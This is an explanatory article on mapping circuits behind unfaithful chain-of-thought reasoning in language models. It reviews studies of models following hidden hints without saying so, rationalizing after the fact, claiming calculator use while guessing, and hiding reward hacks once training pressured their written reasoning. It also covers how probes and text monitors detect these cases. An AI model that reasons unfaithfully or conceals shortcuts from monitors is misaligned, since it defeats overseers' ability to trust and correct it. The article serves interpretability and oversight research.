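# Circuit mapping for unfaithful reasoning in transformer language models

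## What it means for a written chain of thought to be disconnected from the answer

Large language models often answer a question better when they first write out some working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace. A model can write correct-looking steps and take its answer from somewhere else, even though the steps read like an account of how it got there. Someone who has only the transcript usually cannot tell whether this has happened. Researchers try to find out through circuit mapping, in which they search inside the network for the parts that carry the answer and check whether those parts take anything from the written steps.

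The worry dates from 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on multiple-choice prompts whose example questions all had the correct answer under the same letter. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, the models often chose that letter even when it was wrong, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. The same year, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them. They found that models relied heavily on the chain of thought for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

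### From prompt to answer, one token at a time

In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, small sums such as 204 + 443, with an instruction to add stepwise and then output only the total. The model typically splits up the second number. For this sum, it writes 204 + 400 = 604, then 604 + 40 = 644, then 644 + 3 = 647, and gives the user 647.

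All of this comes out one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a number. The network takes the whole text so far, prompt included, and computes a score for every token that could come next. These scores are the logits. The software picks a token on the strength of them, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

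$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_k$ is the text after $k$ rounds, $M$ is the network and $\oplus$ means "append". The final 647 comes out of the same loop as the steps did. By then the trace is just earlier text, which the network may or may not use.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard picture of what happens inside one round. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one, so a head at the position where the answer is due could copy "647" from the last step or "443" from the question. MLP layers transform the vector at each position separately. After the last layer,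 a matrix converts the vector into logits.

Elhage and colleagues also show that where a head attends is separable from what it copies from that position. A head can therefore attend to a position in the trace and copy something other than the number written there.

### How the question can reach the answer

When the network is about to produce the final 647, heads at that position can attend directly to "204 + 443", and later layers can redo the addition. This is the direct route, meaning any influence of the prompt on the answer that bypasses the trace. Kang and colleagues chose three-digit sums partly because the direct route is plausible there, since the model may well be able to add such numbers without writing anything down.

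The question can also affect the answer through the words of the trace, which is the mediated route. The prompt leads to "604", "604" helps produce "644", and eventually an attention head copies "647" from the last step.

Information can also reach the answer by a less obvious route. The residual stream at the position of "644" holds more than the number 644, because attention heads have added information to it from the question and every earlier step. It might contain the digit still to be added, or even the finished sum. Levy and colleagues point out that the network could recompute everything in these stored vectors from the text, and that models keep them only to save work. This is true, but the text includes the prompt, so a vector at a trace position can carry information from the prompt that the written steps don't mention.

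In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) recorded a model's hidden states along its written chain of thought for 1,319 school arithmetic problems. They then inserted these states one at a time into a second run that prompted the model for the answer alone. Without insertions, Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the problems right with this prompt. With them, at least one hidden state led to the right answer for 99.5% of problems, including nearly all of those where the original chain of thought had ended in a wrong answer.

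That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, since "at least one" can mean one success in thousands of attempts. Depending on the layer, between 18% and 33% of the insertions worked. When the researchers replaced the successful vectors with random ones of the same size, about a fifth still worked. Most successes came when the model wrote out steps again. Those outputs were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 10.8% for outputs that gave only a number. So the inserted vector often seems to carry an approach to the problem more than a finished answer. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), supports this interpretation. Rotating a single hidden state per question was enough to make the answer-only prompt produce reasoning, with far fewer tokens than the original traces and more right answers.

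Does this hidden passage count as direct or mediated? It depends on the experiment. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add a hint to a question and split its influence in two. Let $x$ be the plain prompt and $x_h$ the prompt with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the traces that the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)]$$

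$$\text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)]$$

The direct effect is measured by adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the trace written without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out but supplying the trace it produced. Adding the hint can change the residual stream at every position of an unchanged trace, and any effect of those changes on the answer counts as direct. A researcher who swaps the vectors at trace positions would count the same effect as mediated. For this reason alone, two careful studies of one model could report quite different shares of direct and mediated effect.

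Even when a written chain of thought improves accuracy, the answer may not depend on its words. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) points out that the gain could instead come from the extra computation or from the hidden states that the trace helps to organise.

### Replacing a step's text and replacing its activations

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the second step of the sum, 604 + 40, depends on the 604. One way to test this is to change 604 to 704 in the text and see whether the model goes on to write 744. The network now processes 704 from the first layer upwards, but it could also detect the mismatch, because the question and the previous step, with its correct 604, are still in the text. If the model writes 644 anyway, it may never have used the number, or it may have used it and corrected the error.

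The other option, activation patching, is to leave the text alone and replace the vector at the position of "604", at one chosen layer, with a vector from a run where the text had 704. The layers below have already processed the original text, so they encounter no conflict. If the donor run was on a different sum, the new vector also carries other information from that run, such as traces of its question. Patching can therefore change both the represented number and unstated information at one layer, whereas a text edit changes only the words and lets all the downstream computation adjust.

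Kang and colleagues both edited the text of the reasoning steps and swapped the model's activations. After a text edit, the model's next output followed the edit 39.3% of the time on average across the steps. Even at the end, where the model only had to copy the sum from the previous sentence, it followed the edit about half the time. When they swapped activations for the second step, the result depended on the layer. The output mostly followed swaps in roughly layers 5 to 19 and mostly kept the original number for swaps in earlier or later layers. So the same step can appear to be used in the computation or irrelevant to it, depending on where the researcher intervenes.

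In the late layers, replacing information from the trace at its original position may have no effect even if the model used that information. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026) warn in *Bypassing the Rationale* that heads may already have carried it to other positions.

### Kinds of unfaithful trace

A trace is unfaithful if it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, and disconnected if it has little or no influence on that answer. A trace can be unfaithful without being disconnected. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that adds ten to every number it writes in its trace and subtracts ten when it reads the number back. For the sum above, the trace would contain 614, 654 and 657, followed by the answer 647. Every number in the trace is wrong as arithmetic, but the answer depends completely on the trace.

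Here is how the commoner cases might look for 204 + 443. The examples are invented.

| Kind | What the model writes | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning made up after the answer is fixed | The correct steps, then 647 | The model had 647 before the first step |
| Reasoning bent towards a suggested answer | "644 + 13 = 657", then 657 | The user had suggested 657 |
| A guess presented as a calculation | "Using a calculator, I get 637", then 637 | A guess |
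| Silent correction | "744 + 3 = 747", then 647 | Computation outside the written steps |
| Omission | The correct steps, then 647 | The steps, plus a check on the last digit that the model never wrote down |

Silent correction is the only case where the transcript alone shows a break. Anyone who followed the written steps would have ended at 747. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that wrongly calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then later uses the correct 13 without comment. Even so, the break may be local, since later steps can depend on the written 13. Kang and colleagues planted errors in their addition traces and let the model continue. In a hand-labelled sample of 60, the model corrected the error openly in 73.3% of cases, and in 13.3% it reasoned with the error and then gave the right sum without acknowledging the change. A language model that judged all 3,072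 continuations classified only 6.0% as silent corrections, so the rate is uncertain.

Reasoning made up after the fact is harder to classify because, as Lanham and colleagues state, it can still be faithful. If the model had 647 at the outset and the steps also arrive at 647, either the early answer or the steps would be enough to produce the final answer, and only an intervention can show which one it depends on. The model may not always have an early answer. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied multi-step arithmetic in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* and concluded that models compute their answers during the trace.

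When a prompt includes a suggested answer, the model may write reasoning that leads to it, and that reasoning may or may not affect the final answer. If the model writes "644 + 13 = 657" to reach a suggested 657 and then copies the 657, the suggestion acted through the trace. The trace gives a false reason for the answer but is still connected to it. Zaman and Srivastava found this pattern for hints that the traces never mention. When the prompt attributed the hint to a Stanford professor, the indirect effect, through the trace, differed reliably from zero for all three of their smaller models on all three question sets. Some of that effect may be plain copying, where a trace already names its choice before the answer is due. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata, the direct effect, which bypasses the trace, was generally larger. Barez and colleagues report a case where the trace seems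 to have mattered little. A trigonometry prompt included the hint that the answer was 4, and the model produced spurious arithmetic ending in 4, but an analysis of its internals found that those steps had little effect on the answer.

When a model presents a guess as a calculation, the disconnect is between the written reasoning and the process that produced it. *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news account of an Anthropic study, describes Claude 3.5 Haiku writing that it had used a calculator when the researchers' map of its internals showed a guess. The model can still take its answer from the guessed number once it has written it down.

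A chain of thought can omit steps without being unfaithful or disconnected from the answer. Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word each time. That person would write down results without the mental arithmetic behind them, but would still depend entirely on the board. Researchers disagree about how much a trace may leave out. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be complete, though not to match the internal computation one to one. Zaman and Srivastava treat a trace that leaves out a hint as incomplete rather than unfaithful, which seems the better default. The omission becomes misrepresentation when the trace gives a different reason in place of the hint.

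### Circuits, and the other meaning of "faithful"

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Circuit mapping follows the example of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is Mary, and on average the model's logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher than its logit for the wrong one.

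Wang and colleagues traced this to 26 attention heads. Some detect that John occurs twice, others use that signal to keep attention away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. To check the circuit, they replaced the heads outside it with their average activations over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. They also found backup heads that took over the copying when the usual ones were disabled, and a few heads that pushed against the right answer. They did not analyze the MLP layers, although the model could not do the task when all the MLP layers after the first were removed.

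Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model. Lanham and colleagues use "faithful" for stated reasoning that accurately represents the process behind the model's prediction. High faithfulness in the first sense can even be evidence against faithfulness in the second. Suppose a few attention heads reading only "204" and "443" produced the answer 647 as reliably as the full model did, with all activations at the positions of the written steps replaced by averages. The circuit would be highly faithful, which would suggest that the model didn't use the written steps to reach its answer.

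Researchers still use the names task, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), partly because the right answer is a single token and the sentences vary in controlled ways. Traces are less convenient because even a short addition trace takes dozens of runs of the network, one per token, while the GPT-2 circuit is contained in a single run. A map of the last run might show a head copying "647" from the final step. To learn where that "647" came from, a researcher has to map the earlier run that produced it.

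## Choosing cases in which the trace and the answer come apart

Mapping even one short trace takes many runs of the network, so researchers choose their cases before they look inside the model. They want prompts where the model's behaviour already gives good evidence of whether the answer depends on the written steps. If they mislabel a trace as unfaithful when the model relied on it, and then search for attention heads that bypass it, they will probably still find a few that seem to fit.

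### Asking the same question with and without a hint

The usual approach is to add something to the prompt that may change the model's answer. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, records the answer, and asks again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced the answer, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint.

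Zaman and Srivastava added hints to sets of science and general-knowledge questions and gave them to three small models (Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B). The hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer in the prompt's metadata, or black squares marking the correct options in worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. They kept only the questions where the model switched its answer. For every combination of model, question set and hint, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. Nearly all traces omitted it when the hint was metadata or black squares.

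The two prompts can later serve as a clean run and a corrupted run, which differ only in the factor under study. They match better if a professor endorses the model's original choice in one prompt and a different option in the other. If only one prompt mentions a professor, the extra sentence shifts the position of every later token.

This design produces some false alarms. A model may change its answer when asked the same question twice. Zaman and Srivastava avoided random variation in their basic test by always taking the highest-scoring token, but any added sentence can still change the answer when the top options score closely. Correct hints are especially problematic because they only cause a switch on questions that the model first got wrong, and it might have got some of those right on a second try without the hint. Its trace would then count as unfaithful for leaving out a hint that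 it didn't need. Asking each question several times without the hint, and dropping those whose answers vary, removes many of these cases.

The design also misses cases where a hint raises an option's probability, say from 0.20 to 0.45, without changing the answer. It doesn't detect influences that nobody planted. A trace that mentions the hint counts as faithful, even if the rest of its reasoning had no effect on the answer.

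For a circuit study with a few dozen prompts, reading the traces by hand is clearly better than having a language model judge whether they mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava used another language model as a judge, and it agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But mentions are rare, so a judge that almost always answers "no mention" will score well. Only 36% of the traces that the judge marked as mentioning the hint did so, and it found just 31% of those that did. Their main comparisons held up when they kept only traces containing none of the hint's words.

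### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the trace

A hinted pair gives evidence that the hint affected the answer, but not that the trace did. To test the trace's effect, researchers have to change the trace. Lanham and colleagues did this in several ways with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model.

One test cuts the trace off after each sentence and asks for the answer immediately. If the model already gives its eventual answer, the remaining sentences made no difference to it. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, having the trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time. Lanham and colleagues plot how often the early answer matches the final one as more of the trace is kept, and measure the area above that curve. An area near zero means the model hardly needed the trace. AQuA scored 0.44 and the easiest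 science set 0.02. LogiQA, a set of logic questions, came second with 0.26, but the trace raised accuracy on it by only about one percentage point, so a trace can affect a model's answers without making them much more accurate.

Truncation tends to overcount disconnected traces, especially on easy questions. A model that can add 204 and 443 without written steps will still answer 647 when the steps are removed, but it might copy the number from the last step when they are present. An unchanged answer therefore shows that the trace was unnecessary, not that the model didn't use it. Truncation can also undercount disconnected traces, because an abrupt cut is unusual text and may by itself change the model's answer.

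In another test, a second model rewrites one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, and the original model continues from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so the right answer is 7.2%. When the rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%, the original model evidently used the altered step, because it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

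If the model corrects the mistake, however, the answer stays the same and the test wrongly counts the trace as ignored, even though the model read the step closely enough to correct it. Kang and colleagues' addition traces suggest that this could be common, since planted errors were usually corrected openly. Reading the continuation as well as the answer avoids this problem. The test can also overstate the trace's influence, because an answer that changes to match a conspicuous mistake might not have depended on the original, correct sentence.

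Paraphrasing tests whether a trace's wording carries hidden information. Lanham and colleagues had a model reword the beginning of each trace, then regenerated the rest. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact phrasing didn't seem to matter. This test would miss a signal that survives rewording, such as which facts the trace mentions. A paraphrase can also lose content, making the trace look as if it depended on its wording. In one of their published examples, the original ends by naming choice (C), but the paraphrase names no choice.

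These tests often disagree with the hint test. Zaman and Srivastava took traces that omitted the hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many settings, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares, in 60%. In those cases, the answer depended on the trace, even though the hint test had classed the trace as unfaithful.

They also tried making the model forget individual steps by adjusting its parameters. In at least half of the Llama-3.2-3B traces they could test, forgetting at least one of the steps changed the answer. They treat this as evidence that the traces are faithful, but in this test the model answers without writing a trace. The result therefore suggests that the model's direct computation draws on the same knowledge as the written step. The written step itself could still have no effect on the answer, and that difference is crucial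 for circuit mapping.

### Does leaving out the hint make a trace unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava argue for leniency because a transformer's computation is spread over many parts, and a short trace must leave most of it out. A trace may also omit a hint for a simpler reason. Writing "604" gives later steps a number they can use, whereas repeating a hint adds little because attention heads can read it in the prompt at any time. A model might therefore leave out the hint even if it is not concealing anything.

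To tell incomplete traces from unfaithful ones, they sampled 128 traces per question and calculated a score called faithful@k. For one question, let $n$ be the number of traces that end in the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that mention the hint. Then

$$\text{faithful@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

where the average is over questions. This is the chance that at least one of $k$ traces mentions the hint. With the professor hint, Gemma's score came close to 0.9 at $k = 16$, while both Llama models stayed below 0.5. With metadata or black squares, more samples made little difference for any of the three. For Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the score rose with every kind of hint.

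Zaman and Srivastava take the rise in faithful@k as a sign that the traces that omit the hint are merely incomplete. This seems too generous, because the score can never fall as $k$ grows and will rise whenever a few traces mention the hint. If every trace had an independent 13% chance of mentioning it, sixteen traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. They reply to the charge of cherry-picking that the curves differ sharply between hints, but different base rates would produce that too, since the score rises slowly when the base rate is near zero. Faithful@k does establish that a model can mention the hint. It also supplies traces that are useful for circuit mapping because they share a prompt and an answer but differ in whether they mention the hint.

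A better argument for taking silent traces seriously is that a hint could slightly tilt each of the many small choices a model makes while writing a trace, such as which fact to bring up, which option to examine next or whether to go back and check something. Suppose that a trace consists of 21 independent choices between two answers and that the majority wins. If the hint raises the chance of favouring its answer from 50% to 60% at every choice, the hinted answer wins about 83% of the time instead of half. No single sentence looks odd, and the final answer depends entirely on the trace.

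One way to look for a hint's effect on a reasoning trace is to take a trace the model wrote with the hint, copy its opening sentences into a prompt without the hint, and let the model continue. In a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1, the hinted answer generally became more likely as researchers copied more sentences, so the hint's effect seemed to build up along the trace.

Zaman and Srivastava found something compatible with this in Llama-3.2-3B using the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to vectors from earlier layers to see which words they make most likely. In traces that never mention the professor, the logit lens showed words related to the hint around "however", near the word "answer" and at the start of numbered steps. The researchers searched for such positions, so the result doesn't show how often this happens or whether it changes anything,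 but the hint could plausibly influence the reasoning there.

Nudged traces can still mislead someone who reads them to catch a model doing something wrong, because a biased selection of arguments looks like a balanced one. It makes sense to label separately whether the trace mentions the hint and how much of the hint's effect goes through the trace. Nudging also makes circuit mapping harder. If the effect is spread over twenty sentences, intervening on any one of them may barely change the answer, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the trace has no effect.

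### Measuring the direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, the method behind Zaman and Srivastava's direct and indirect effects, quantifies the second label. The direct effect is measured by adding the hint but keeping the trace from the plain prompt, and the indirect effect by keeping the plain prompt but swapping in the trace from the hinted prompt. These are called the natural direct effect and the natural indirect effect because the model would have produced each trace by itself in one of the two conditions.

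The following probabilities of the hinted answer are invented.

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.35 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15, and the indirect effect is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. The total effect is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, which is less than the sum of the direct and indirect effects (0.65).

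Nothing has gone wrong with the measurement. Each part starts from the condition with neither the hint nor the hinted trace, and the hint does less once the hinted trace is there. It then raises the probability only from 0.70 to 0.80. The discrepancy is the interaction between the two:

$$0.80 - 0.35 - 0.70 + 0.20 = -0.05$$

Adding this interaction to the direct and indirect effects gives the total effect. A negative interaction means the two routes overlap, so the trace has already done some of what the hint would otherwise do directly. Some overlap can arise because a probability cannot go above 1. The log-odds scale has no such ceiling, but the overlap remains here. On that scale, the direct effect is 0.77 and the indirect effect is 2.23, while the total is 2.77, which is less than their sum of 3.00.

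With these numbers, the place to start looking is the mediated route, meaning the heads that read the trace when the model produces its answer and the earlier forward passes in which the hint shaped the trace. The direct route is also worth searching, but its apparent size depends on which trace is in place. A researcher who blocks it with the hinted trace in place will see a drop of 0.10 instead of 0.15, and might dismiss a head that matters. A positive interaction would suggest a different kind of circuit, perhaps one that uses the trace's conclusion only if the prompt supports it.

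Zaman and Srivastava's measurements on real models varied a good deal. With the professor hint, the direct effect was larger for Gemma on both sets of science questions, while for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on general knowledge and one of the science sets. The black squares hint worked mostly through the trace. So a circuit found with one hint may not be the one that matters for another, even in the same model.

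The traces influenced answers both by making the hinted option more likely and by making the other options less likely. This is a reason to measure the logit difference (the model's score for the hinted option minus its score for the original one) instead of the score for the hinted option alone. For Qwen-3-32B with metadata hints, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the traces written under the hint pushed the model away from the hinted answer on average.

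Before swapping the traces, a researcher can remove any closing sentence that names an answer, to measure how much the reasoning contributes beyond letting the model copy that answer.

### Contradictions and small trained models

Models may behave differently when nobody is steering them towards an answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to 7,400 pairs of ordinary questions about things like the areas of US counties and the lengths of books. They asked separately whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X, so a model that answered yes to both had to be wrong at least once.

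Ten traces were sampled per question, and a pair of questions counted as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The share of right answers had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. The model had to lean towards yes or no across that whole type of question. And the question with more wrong answers had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean. Between about 3% and 20% of pairs met these conditions, depending on the model. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

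Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes 25 times out of 25 to a question comparing the release dates of two films, and 23 times out of 25 to the reversed question. Its traces gave different dates for the more obscure film, whose release date the model could not recall.

The model may have arrived at yes first and then produced a date to match. Alternatively, the wording of the question may have affected which date the model produced, and the answer may have followed from the date. In that case, the trace is wrong but connected to the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because a probe (a classifier trained on internal activations) could partly detect the lean before the reasoning began, but they acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation. Copying the date from one trace into the other would be an obvious next test.

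The hand-labelled sample includes a clearer mismatch between trace and answer, in which the model reasons identically about two questions that need opposite answers, then answers yes to both or no to both. This appeared in 84.4% of the labelled pairs from Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking. Unfortunately, DeepSeek R1, the only model in the sample with public weights, showed the pattern in only one of its 29 pairs.

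With planted hints, the researcher knows the cause but not the route. With contradictions, both are uncertain. Small transformers trained for the purpose avoid both problems, at a considerable cost in realism. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer networks from scratch on chains such as

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96$$

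The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. In some training examples, a random number replaced one of the multiplied numbers in the prompt, and in some, a random number replaced the 18 in the middle step. The final answer always came from the uncorrupted chain. If the middle steps are unreliable enough, a network can therefore make fewer errors by skipping them and computing the answer from the prompt.

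Changing the middle step reveals which method a network uses. If the 18 in that step is changed to 50, a network that reasons stepwise will answer 31, since 50 − 19 = 31, while one that skips the step will still answer 96. Without this change, the two networks can look identical, because both can write correct chains.

One network, trained with noise in 1% of prompts and 10% of middle steps, went from stepwise to skip-step reasoning during a single training run. It first followed the written step, then went through a mixed period in which it answered almost at random when the prompt and the step disagreed, and by the end relied mostly on the prompt. A network trained with both noise rates at 10% stayed in the mixed period, and one trained with more noise in the prompt than in the step kept following the step.

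At each level of prompt noise, the final network's reliance on the middle step fell sharply once noise in that step passed a threshold. Networks trained without noise also used the middle step, although ignoring it would have worked equally well. Wang and colleagues think this is because working from that step takes one operation instead of the two needed from the prompt. In support of this, networks tolerated more noise in the step before switching to the prompt when the sum was harder.

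A researcher could test a circuit-mapping method on copies of such a network saved before and after the switch. If the method can't tell the copies apart, there is little reason to trust it on a large model. Passing the test would be weaker evidence, because these chains have one middle step and eleven tokens. The networks also learned only by predicting the next token, while reasoning models usually go through reinforcement learning as well.

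### How often recent models leave hints out

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the broadest figures for models with public weights, from tests of 12 reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the share of traces that acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time, but hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time. An earlier evaluation by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

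These percentages depend on the classification method and on which text counts as the trace. Young reports that three automatic methods of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in the form of a user's suggestion, agreement between methods was sometimes barely better than chance. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answer texts. Young suspects that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but it may also be missing because final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, labelling cases from the answer text alone would count many as unacknowledged even though the reasoning mentions the hint.

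The leading closed models are harder to assess because users see only a summary of their reasoning. These include OpenAI's closed GPT models, Google's Gemini models, and recent Claude models such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. A summary may leave out a hint that the full trace mentioned. These models still follow hints, though generally less often when the hint is wrong. Outside researchers also can't inspect their activations, so cases for circuit mapping mostly have to come from open models.

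Training can also make silent cases more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces Google's approach to safety for that model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. The share of reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task as intended) that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Vocabulary related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks rose by that much too, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled.

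In a comparable run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the training process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the written reasoning probably caused the decline. Copies of the model from the beginning and end of a run with that pressure would be excellent for circuit mapping, because a researcher could compare how closely related networks take the same kind of shortcut with and without writing about it.

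## Checking whether the answer was settled before the trace was written

When a model gives the same answer with and without its trace, it may have computed that answer before writing the trace, or only at the end, directly from the prompt. Removing or editing the trace can't distinguish these cases, because the answer stays the same in both. The activations just before the trace begins offer some evidence of which occurred, and reading them takes much less work than mapping a circuit.

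### Training a probe at the end of the prompt

To train a probe for an early answer, a researcher runs the model on several hundred questions, saves the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and lets the model write its trace and answer. The probe is a classifier that learns to predict the final answers from the saved vectors. If it can predict the answers to new questions, it must be using something that the model derived from the prompt alone.

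Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used a very simple probe on yes-or-no questions, such as whether "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" is a plausible sentence. They saved the vectors at the colon of "Let's think step by step:" and averaged them separately for the questions that the model went on to answer yes and no. The probe is the difference between the averages:

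$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The probe's score for a new question is the cosine similarity between that question's vector and $w$. Cox and colleagues randomized the order of options A and B so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUC, which is the chance that it scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5. A question's wording may give away the answer, so the probe should be compared with a classifier that sees only the text. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which covers a model trained to reason about whether to intervene or abstain, a probe before the trace reached 0.664, only slightly above a text-only classifier's 0.631, so it gives little evidence of an early decision. The decision became clearly readable only at the end of the trace. When the model had to decide without reasoning,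 a probe at the same pre-trace position reached 0.997, as expected, since the decision was the next thing the model wrote.

A researcher can train probes on the same vectors to predict different labels, such as the final answer, the hinted option, or whether the model will switch to the hinted option. The labels that a probe can predict are candidates for the variable to trace through the network. Training a separate probe for each layer and position shows where that variable becomes readable, which narrows down where to intervene.

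### Predicting whether a model will follow a hint

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, applied this to prompts with and without a hint. They tested Qwen-3-8B with its thinking mode on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B on four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC-Challenge (school science), CommonsenseQA and AQuA. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in as the model's own earlier reply, or a metadata tag marking one option as correct. For each question, they hinted at every option in turn, and the model's answers determined the label.

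| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same as without the hint |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |

The filled-in reply produced the most motivated cases and the metadata tag the fewest. Models resisted most often on AQuA. For the expert and metadata hints, Mirtaheri and Belkin discarded traces containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata", so that the probes had to work on traces that didn't openly mention the hint.

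Motivated and aligned cases are hard to tell apart from the text because both end in the hinted option. The researchers used GPT-5-nano as a text monitor, giving it the prompt, trace and answer and asking whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. A probe on the last layer, applied before the trace was written, did about as well as this monitor. A probe applied at the end of the trace did much better for Qwen and Gemma and slightly better for Llama. In a harder test, which required separating motivated cases from both aligned and resistant ones, the pre-trace probe's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82.

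The comparison with the monitor probably makes the probes look better than they are, because they were trained on thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor was a small language model given only instructions. A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison. It's also unclear what the early probe detects. In aligned cases, the hint matches the answer the model would have given without it, so a probe could separate these from motivated cases by detecting whether the hint conflicts with that answer. That would be evidence that the model had an answer early, but not that it had decided early to follow the hint.

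Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to recover the hinted option along the trace. For Qwen on MMLU with the expert hint, probe accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They suggest that the model re-engages with the hint as it nears its answer.

The high start is unsurprising because the expert's opinion comes just before the instruction to think step by step. The dip to near-chance accuracy shows only that the middle tokens don't carry the hint in a form the probe can read. Each probe reads the vector at only one token, and the hint is still in the prompt, so the model hasn't necessarily lost it. The rise at the end is the most useful part for circuit mapping because it suggests looking for heads that bring the hint back at those positions, at around layers 16 to 24.

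### Why readable information may go unused

At the end of the trace, the probe could also read the hinted option when the model had answered something else. So a successful probe shows that information is present in a vector, but later layers may ignore it or give more weight to something else. A probe can also do some of the computation itself. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a nonlinear probe, which mostly beat linear ones, and the model may have no component that extracts the information in the same way.

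In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a model reads a list that assigns a task to each of several entities, then some distracting text, and has to name one entity's task. The paper measures a probe's accuracy on only the trials where the model's output is wrong. Above-chance accuracy means that the information was available but didn't determine the output. In another check, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits activations into features and compares the features that align best with a probe to the features that most affect the model's choice between "True" and "False".

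### Steering an early answer

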